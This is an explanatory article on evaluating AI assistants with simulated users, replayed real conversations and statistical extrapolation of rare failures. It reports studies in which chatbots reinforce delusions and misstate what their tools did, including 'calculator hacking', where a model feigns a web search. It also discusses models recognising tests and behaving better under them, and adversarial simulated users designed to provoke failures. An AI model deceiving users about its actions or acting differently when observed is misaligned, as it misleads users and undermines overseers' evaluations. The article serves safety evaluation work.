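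Chopra and colleagues also tested whether varied customers help train an assistant. They trained Gemma 4 31B on conversations with either standard customers or a mixture that included evolved ones, using the same number of training steps. Both versions then served four kinds of difficult customer from another benchmark. On retail tasks, average success rose from 21.3% to 25.0%, which is the 17% relative improvement in the paper's abstract. With 40 tasks for each kind of customer, that is 40 successes out of 160 instead of 34, and five of the extra six came from confused customers. The airline results are harder to interpret, because the average given for the assistant trained on standard customers (40.0%) doesn't match its four individual scores, which average 33.8%. The training gain is therefore plausible but not well established.

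### Weighting failures by real frequency

Paglieri and colleagues point out that a developer who has covered the full range of users can afterwards resample them to match any real frequencies. For a test, the developer can keep all the conversations and weight the results. If group g makes up a share w_g of all users, and the assistant fails with a fraction r_g of them, the overall failure rate is

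R = Σ w_g · r_g.

Suppose the assistant fails with 30% of a group that makes up 0.1% of users, and with 0.1% of everyone else. Then

R = 0.001 · 0.30 + 0.999 · 0.001 = 0.0003 + 0.000999 = 0.0013.

The rare group contains only one user in 1,000 but produces 0.0003 / 0.0013, or 23%, of all failures. If the developer can run 1,000 conversations, one per simulated user, they could draw users in proportion to each group's prevalence or take 500 from each group.

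| | Drawn by prevalence | 500 per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected conversations with the rare group | 1 | 500 |
| Chance of seeing the assistant fail with the rare group | 26% | almost 100% |
| Typical error in the rare group's failure rate | usually impossible to estimate | 2 percentage points |
| Typical error in R | 0.0011 | 0.0014 |

The equal split is much better for finding and measuring the rare group's failures. It is slightly worse for estimating R, because only 500 conversations remain for the other 99.9% of users, who produce 77% of the failures. The typical error (standard error) in R is

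√( Σ w_g² · r_g(1 − r_g) / n_g ),

where n_g is the number of simulated conversations with group g. This is smallest when n_g is proportional to w_g · √(r_g(1 − r_g)), which here means about 14 conversations with the rare group and 986 with everyone else. Even 14 conversations give a 99% chance of seeing the group's failure at least once. But the typical error in R would still be 0.0010, not much less than R itself, so 1,000 conversations are too few to estimate such a low rate well however the developer divides them.

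The developer needs a rough estimate of each r_g to choose this split, so it makes sense to start with a small test of equal size for every group. Oversampling is most useful in that first test because it shows which groups the assistant handles badly.

The correction also assumes that the shares w_g are right, but they are usually uncertain for rare groups. If the developer found ten members of the rare group among 10,000 real users, the group's share could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. Across that range, the group would produce 13% to 36% of all failures.

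The shares must also be measured in the same unit as the failures. If members of the rare group have five times as many conversations as other users, they account for about 0.5% of conversations. With the failure rates per conversation unchanged, they would then produce 60% of all failed conversations. A developer who used the group's share of users instead would greatly underestimate that figure.

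The assumption that the assistant fails as often with simulated members of a group as with real ones is harder to satisfy. Suppose the simulated members are all extreme cases and the assistant fails with 30% of them, but would fail with only 5% of the real members. The group's real share of all failures is then 5%, not the 23% estimated from the simulation. Correct weights can't fix this, because they change how much each group counts, not how its simulated members behave. The developer's labels may also be unreliable. Chopra and colleagues' program labelled the legal clerk as someone who doesn't hold back information, then wrote instructions telling him to hold back his email address.

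Engineers who test self-driving cars have long had the same problem, since a car may travel a great distance before another driver cuts in dangerously. In simulation, they can make such drivers more common and then weight the results to correct for it. If dangerous drivers appear 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on real roads, a crash with one of them counts as a thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, works well when engineers can describe a manoeuvre by a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and know from recorded traffic how common each combination is. A conversation is much harder to describe this way, so developers of assistants usually have to assign one weight to each group of users, and the accuracy of the correction depends on how they choose the groups.

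### Selecting profiles to match a population

Weights can also determine which profiles enter a population. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, wanted simulated people for social science whose personalities are distributed like those of real people. They had a language model write more than 160,000 profiles from blogs, Reddit and Twitter. They then had a model answer a Big Five personality questionnaire as each profile, and compared the answers with those of a million people.

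They begin with importance selection. For profile i with answers xᵢ, they calculate

weight = p_human(xᵢ) / p_profiles(xᵢ),

where p_human is how common such answers are among people and p_profiles is how common they are among the profiles. If 2% of people but only 0.5% of profiles give similar answers, the weight is 4. If 1% of people and 4% of profiles do, it is 0.25. Hu and colleagues keep the 70% of profiles with the highest weights.

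Discarding profiles whose weight is below a cutoff can remove a rare kind of person completely. Suppose 0.1% of people and 0.5% of profiles share an unusual personality. Each of these profiles has a weight of 0.2 (0.1% divided by 0.5%), and if that is below the cutoff, they all disappear. Drawing profiles at random in proportion to their weights would make them less common without eliminating them.

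They then use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Imagine each profile as a pile of sand and each real person as a hole, with all piles the same size and all holes the same size. The cost of moving sand from profile i to person j grows with the difference between their answers:

C_ij = Σ ω_k · (x_ik − y_jk)²,

where x_ik and y_jk are the answers of the profile and the person to question k, and ω_k is how much that question counts. The method finds the cheapest way to fill all the holes, with a small adjustment that spreads the sand out and makes the calculation easier. If too many profiles have similar answers, some of their sand has to travel far. Hu and colleagues calculate the average cost c̄ᵢ for each profile and draw the final population with probabilities proportional to exp(−c̄ᵢ/τ), where τ controls how strongly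 cost matters. Profiles that fit nearby people are therefore more likely to be chosen.

This may also disadvantage rare people. If no profile closely resembles an unusual person, that person has to be matched to profiles that are only somewhat similar. The imperfect match counts against those profiles and makes them less likely to be drawn, even though they are the best available.

The method matches a population fairly well. On three questionnaires that Hu and colleagues had not used for selection, their population had an average error of 0.226, compared with 0.337 for the best existing set of profiles. Their plots show that it also covered people with low extraversion and low emotional stability, whom the other sets mostly missed. But their profiles already had an error of 0.239 before selection, so nearly nine-tenths of the improvement came from the profiles.

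Choosing profiles to match a population is different from choosing them to find an assistant's failures. Hu and colleagues removed posts that a language model had labelled harmful, for instance because they contained violence, along with Reddit posts and tweets of fewer than 300 characters. They also excluded anyone with fewer than six remaining posts. These rules are reasonable for writing detailed profiles of ordinary people. However, a safety tester might need profiles of the people who wrote the harmful posts, and the rules also exclude anyone who writes only short messages like "half that".

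### Users designed to make an assistant fail

Other developers start from the failures they want to find. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues tested an assistant that helps sellers sign up for a programme. They built simulated sellers from business figures and added ten adversarial archetypes (kinds of user meant to cause trouble) aimed at five ways such assistants fail. A basic assistant failed with 61% of the adversarial sellers, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50%. A third design, which tracks its estimate of the state of the conversation, reached the goal 75% to 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose this design using the results for each kind of failure.

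The comparison is useful for that decision, but 61% isn't an estimate of how often the basic assistant would fail with customers. The sellers' data were synthetic, though generated to match the statistical properties of real data, and the adversarial sellers were difficult by design. Zhang and colleagues also found that behaviour often didn't change in proportion to the seven personality settings, so a developer can't assume that setting impatience to 90% of its maximum will reproduce the most impatient 10% of real sellers.

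*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August, describes SIM-VAIL, the most thorough test of this kind. SIM-VAIL creates 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a false belief, help with a risky plan or emotional dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model then rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

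Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and least common with those who had obsessive–compulsive disorder. But users with obsessive–compulsive disorder received much worse replies when they sought dependence on the chatbot or help with something risky than when they sought reassurance. A test with one profile per disorder could have missed this difference, which is a reason to cover combinations of disorder and aim. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies, so the vulnerability also mattered.

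Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Anthropic's models also played the users and rated the replies, which could have biased the scores in Claude's favour. When GPT-5 did both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that it would still have had the lowest score, but they compare 1.9 with the scores Anthropic's models gave the other chatbots. All nine chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking doesn't describe current ones.

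To check the language model's ratings, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with the model's and at 0.41 with each other's. The model's ratings are thus about as reliable as another clinician's, so any single rating is quite uncertain. The clinicians considered 80% of the exchanges broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% clearly artificial.

### How risk builds up over a conversation

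The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially with psychosis and mania. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that ordinary supportive behaviour can worsen a user's problem. Agreeing once may be harmless, but repeated agreement can strengthen a delusion. Risk followed four patterns, most of which a test with single messages would miss: it stayed low, rose gradually, jumped after the first turn, or rose and then declined.

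An experiment provides better evidence that the chatbot's own replies matter. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7, replaced that reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unchanged version, and a difference of about 0.4 points remained over the following five turns.

The size of the rise is less certain. The simulated users were told to provoke a failure and had up to ten attempts to find an approach that worked. Each conversation ended once the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that the analysis filled the missing turns by copying the last score. This would exaggerate the rise, since conversations that ended in a failure would keep a high score up to the tenth turn. The final paper's test of the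 rise has 7,289 degrees of freedom, which can't exceed the number of scores used. Only 6,329 turns took place, so the test probably still includes copied scores.

The same reviewer pointed out that a ten-turn limit doesn't reflect the long relationships some people have with chatbots, which can involve thousands of messages. So the test may exaggerate how quickly risk builds up and miss harm that takes weeks to develop.

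### Possible failures and their frequency

A sceptic could object that designed users show only that a failure is possible, not that it is common. In SIM-VAIL, for example, psychosis and mania account for 12 of the 30 profiles (40%), while OpenAI estimates that they affect 0.07% of weekly users. They are therefore about 570 times as common in the test, so the average score over all 810 conversations doesn't reflect any chatbot's actual user population.

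Reweighting the profiles would not be enough to estimate how often these failures happen with real users. Nobody has published the share of users who match each of the 30 profiles. Even with these shares, the failure rates would come from simulated users who were trying to make the chatbot fail, and most people with a mental illness are not. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their result a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't represent everyone. The term is reasonable if it means that at least these kinds of failure exist, but not if it means a minimum frequency, since real users may provoke the failures much less often.

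The profiles also describe typical patients. Another reviewer objected that people express the same condition very differently depending on factors such as gender, ethnicity and education. SIM-VAIL has only one profile for each combination of vulnerability and aim, so it covers rare groups but leaves out most of the variation within them. A real person with psychosis who doesn't write like the profile could receive better or worse replies than those in the test.

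But the objection doesn't make designed users much less useful for improving an assistant. If a chatbot helps a manic user plan something dangerous, the developer can try to fix this without knowing whether it happens to ten people a week or 10,000. The developer can also compare two versions of a chatbot fairly, as long as both are tested with the same profiles. Frequency matters mainly when the developer has to decide which failure to fix first, or whether a remaining failure is rare enough to release the assistant.

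For that decision, prevalence at least provides an upper limit. A group that makes up a share w_g of users can add at most w_g to the overall failure rate. On OpenAI's figures, a failure that affects only users with signs of psychosis or mania can reach at most 560,000 people a week, and the true number could be far lower.

Sometimes a developer can estimate the failure rate much more closely by using designed users to find the conditions for a failure and real conversations to count how often those conditions occur. In the example with seven simulated users, the test shows that the assistant still refuses after five repeats but complies by the tenth. The developer can run users with six to nine repeats to find the exact point. If that point is ten, the developer can then search the log for people who repeated a refused request at least ten times. If two in 1,000 did, the failure rate is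 about 0.2%, and the simulated users never had to appear in realistic proportions. This works because the failure depends on something easy to count. It is much harder when the failure depends on how desperate a person seems, or on several things that rarely occur together.

Designed users can also represent rare moments in ordinary people's lives. A developer could start with the man who wants a shorter cover letter, keep his task and short messages, and add an instruction that after the third turn he says he has lost his job and sees no reason to go on. By varying the task and when the change comes, the developer could test whether the assistant notices despair in the middle of unrelated work. To weight the results, the developer would need the share of ordinary conversations in which such a change occurs, not the share of users who are generally in crisis.

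## Replaying real conversations and estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer who has a log can also test without simulated users, by having the new assistant answer messages that real people wrote to the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's form of this replay, called Deployment Simulation. It keeps rare users in the test, but it can only find failures common enough to appear in a sample. For rarer failures, researchers have tried to extrapolate from near misses.

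### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI's software removes identifying information from recent conversations, draws user messages at random, and cuts each conversation off after the drawn message. The candidate, the model OpenAI may release, then writes the next reply. Suppose the man with the cover letter pasted it into the chat, got a draft that was too long and wrote "half that". If the software draws that message, the candidate receives his request, the old model's draft and "half that", and writes a new draft.

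A language model grades this reply in 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as unsafe help with self-harm or agreement with delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. An automated audit also searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies in each category is the forecast. After release, the same graders check the forecast against the model's replies to real users.

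In replay, every user message comes from a person, including those from the night when the man had lost his job. Nobody has to write a profile, so replay loses nothing by averaging over a group. GroupPersona also begins with real openings, but a language model writes the rest of the user's messages.

Sampling messages rather than users gives very persistent users extra weight, because they send more messages. Suppose that two of 1,000 users repeat a refused request 30 times and the other 998 write four messages each. The two persistent users write 62 of the 4,054 messages, and 42 of their messages are the tenth repeat or later. If the candidate complies from the tenth repeat on, a random sample of 500 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one such failure.

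### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and made forecasts for the last three. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. The table shows some of the forecast rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
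| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row was almost exactly right, even though the rate tripled. Emotional reliance, which matters more for vulnerable users, more than doubled, but its forecast was too low by a factor of three.

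OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all three releases. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The forecasts also predicted whether a problem would grow or shrink. In nine categories of harmful content, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions, and replay got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so the test couldn't predict any change. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

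Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a simpler method, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in eight, but a developer only learns which categories those are after release.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the method and registered a second set after the release, but before seeing the results. The first set did not do significantly better than either alternative. The second did significantly better than the difficult prompts, but the researchers later found errors in the data for both comparisons, and they don't treat the corrected result as confirmatory.

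### Calculator hacking and the recognition of tests

Calculator hacking is a form of deception that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. OpenAI writes at one point in its announcement that replay revealed this before release, but OpenAI did the analysis afterwards, and replay would have found the behaviour if run in time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

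The forecast for calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the study. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages that users had written to GPT-5.4 itself. This ruled out a change in users, so any remaining difference from the observed rates had to come from the test's software and tools. Most of the largest errors came from this source. Without those errors, the worst would have been a factor of about 2.5.

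Replay also makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, and a model that notices might behave better. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In each of six groups of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The comparison didn't include simulated users, but Mehri and colleagues' simple classifier could distinguish them from real users at least 91% of the time, so a capable model might too.

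### The floor of one in 200,000 messages

OpenAI says that in these experiments, replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That limit roughly matches the amount of data, which was about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contained one case, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fortieth of the estimated rate to more than five times the estimate.

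The lowest rate a test can detect applies to the assistant's failures, which can be much rarer than the user behaviour that leads to them. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 200,000 messages would contain about 20 examples. If the assistant mishandled one in 100 of these, the expected number of failures would be 0.2, and the test would probably find none. At a billion messages a day, the same rate would produce about 1,000 failures daily.

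New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than known kinds to be noticed. Williams and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. On that basis, they calculated that an audit of about 700,000 conversations would reliably catch new misbehaviour that occurs in at least 0.003% of conversations, or one in 35,000.

Replaying more conversations makes it possible to detect rarer failures, but progress is slow. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this can't help with failures that no old conversation could trigger.

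### What the log cannot contain

In replay, the user never reacts to the new reply. If the candidate asks the man which half of his letter matters most, we can't know what he would have answered. If the sampled message is his later complaint about the wrong job title, the candidate has to respond to the old model's mistake, even if it would never have made that mistake.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may be true of most of the 20 categories, but it is less reassuring for harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a new assistant agrees with a delusional user slightly more at every turn. Replay can test its reply to a long logged conversation, but the old assistant wrote all the earlier replies, so the log doesn't show how the conversation would have developed with the new one.

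The old assistant also influenced how long people persisted. If it gave in at the third repeat of a request, even the most persistent users had no reason to continue, so the log contains no tenth repeat. Replaying the log would then miss a candidate assistant that gives in only at the tenth, but a simulated user designed to repeat the request 30 times would reveal it.

Future users may also differ from past ones, for instance because a new model attracts people with new tasks. The change in users between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small errors, but these were similar products released only months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against applying the result to a sudden change in what a model can do.

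The sample excludes business customers, users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, conversations with attached files, and "temporary chats", which people can choose for privacy. If people use temporary chats more often when they write about something shameful or frightening, the sample contains too few of those conversations.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. In 64% of comparisons, WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, when guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for a rough comparison, but it can't include rare behaviour that has emerged since 2024.

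### When the tools are simulated

An assistant that edits files or sends messages can't safely repeat an old task on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model invent the results of the assistant's actions. If the assistant runs a command, the second model writes the computer's output.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to online services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

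This is a strong result, but it depends on how good the judging model is. A language model that invents typical results may again leave out rare ones, such as a server that fails halfway through. Access to the original session helps because the second model can copy a failure that really happened, but it helps less when the candidate takes a different path.

### Forecasting from near misses

Below the floor, a test contains no failures to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measure how close each query comes to causing one. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query x has an elicitation probability:

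p(x) = the probability that a randomly sampled reply to x shows the behaviour.

A query with p(x) = 0.0001 looks safe in almost any test, but it would cause a failure about once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set tend to grow predictably with the number of queries. They first convert each probability into a score,

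ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries whose score is above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score Q(n) that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so

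Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. These two probabilities have scores of −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through the two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. For 100,000 queries, Q is about −1.41, which corresponds to a probability of exp(−exp(1.41)), or 1.7%.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
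| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

With one reply per query, the developer would almost certainly have seen no failure among the 1,000 queries. But according to the forecast, a much larger set would contain a query that fails about once in 60 attempts. The overall risk can be high even without such a query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

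To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. They also forecast the highest elicitation probability across a wider range of set sizes. Of those forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two numbers cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the errors averaged less than two percentage points.

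Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per query and searched them for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the small and large query sets always came from the same source.

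### Later tests

The forecast did worse on messages from real people. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain the error for the highest score as the sum of three main parts:

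forecast − actual = T + C − G.

T is noise from fitting a line to a few scores, and it usually makes the forecast slightly too high. C comes from curvature, since the true tail may bend away from the line in either direction. G is zero unless the large set contains a rare, risky kind of query that the small set lacks. In that case G is positive, because the line is fitted only to scores from ordinary queries and does not account for the risky ones.

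Schwarzer and Niekum train the model itself until its highest scores follow a line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. But this training requires scores from a large set of similar queries, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of query that nobody has collected.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It uses importance sampling, as engineers do when testing self-driving cars, and draws the samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often. The method requires access to the model's internals.

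They also forecast the highest risk among unseen queries and report that the forecasts were reliable, but the test was fairly easy. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and split them at random into two sets, so most questions appeared in both, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

### Whose tail the line describes

Extrapolation does not account for kinds of messages missing from the population that was sampled. Suppose the 1,000 queries in the numerical example came from simulated users, and the simulator never produces a kind of message that makes up 0.2% of real traffic and has a 50% chance of causing a failure. Among 100,000 real messages, 200 would be of this kind, and they would cause about 100 failures. The forecast would still put the highest elicitation probability at 1.7%.

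Testing a million simulated queries would only give a more precise estimate of the simulator's own tail. A sample of 1,000 real messages would have an 86% chance of containing at least one message of the missing kind. For a kind that makes up one message in 100,000, the chance would be only 1%, so real data can also leave out kinds of message that matter. Since the method uses only the ten highest scores, a few missing messages can change the whole line.

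A simulator that covers every topic can still distort the tail, because wording alone can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The original question had a 0.00001% chance of a harmful answer, while one of 25 rewordings with the same meaning had a 0.14% chance, about 10,000 times as high. If simulated users all write in the same polite, complete sentences, the highest chance of a harmful answer among their requests may be far from the highest among real users' requests.

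*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a randomly generated string of words makes a model write an extremely long reply. The researchers turn random numbers into strings, then search step by step for strings that produce longer replies. If 10% of strings pass a first length threshold, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%, and each step needs only a modest sample. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 replies. But the estimates changed substantially with the method of generating strings, and Eshra and colleagues say the estimates don't measure how often such replies occur in deployment.

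### What each method can establish

Replay, simulated users and extrapolation answer different questions, so a good result from one doesn't make the others unnecessary.

| | Replay | Simulated users | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the messages | Real users of an earlier assistant | A language model | Depends on the sample |
| What it can establish | How often the next reply fails | That a failure is possible, and how a conversation can lead to it | Roughly how risky the worst of many more queries will be |
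| Whether users react to the new assistant | No | Yes | Not in the tests so far |
| What limits it for rare failures | Sample size and gaps in the log | Whether the simulator can produce the behaviour | Whether the sample contains the risky kind of query |

Replay and designed users can each catch the assistant that gives in at the tenth repeat. Extrapolating from conversations with up to five repeats can catch it only if the risk rises gradually, for example from 0.001% after three repeats to 0.1% after five. If the risk is zero until the tenth repeat, the scores from those shorter conversations contain no sign of it.

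A developer could also combine the methods. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the evaluation queries from past usage, so a developer could sample 1,000 real conversation openings, have the candidate answer each one 100 times, and fit the line to the results. This would require 100,000 replies, and the openings would come from real users, but the estimate would still cover only the next reply. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to whole conversations by adding a model of how the user responds at each turn. That model would be another user simulator, and its simulated users would have to include the rare ones.
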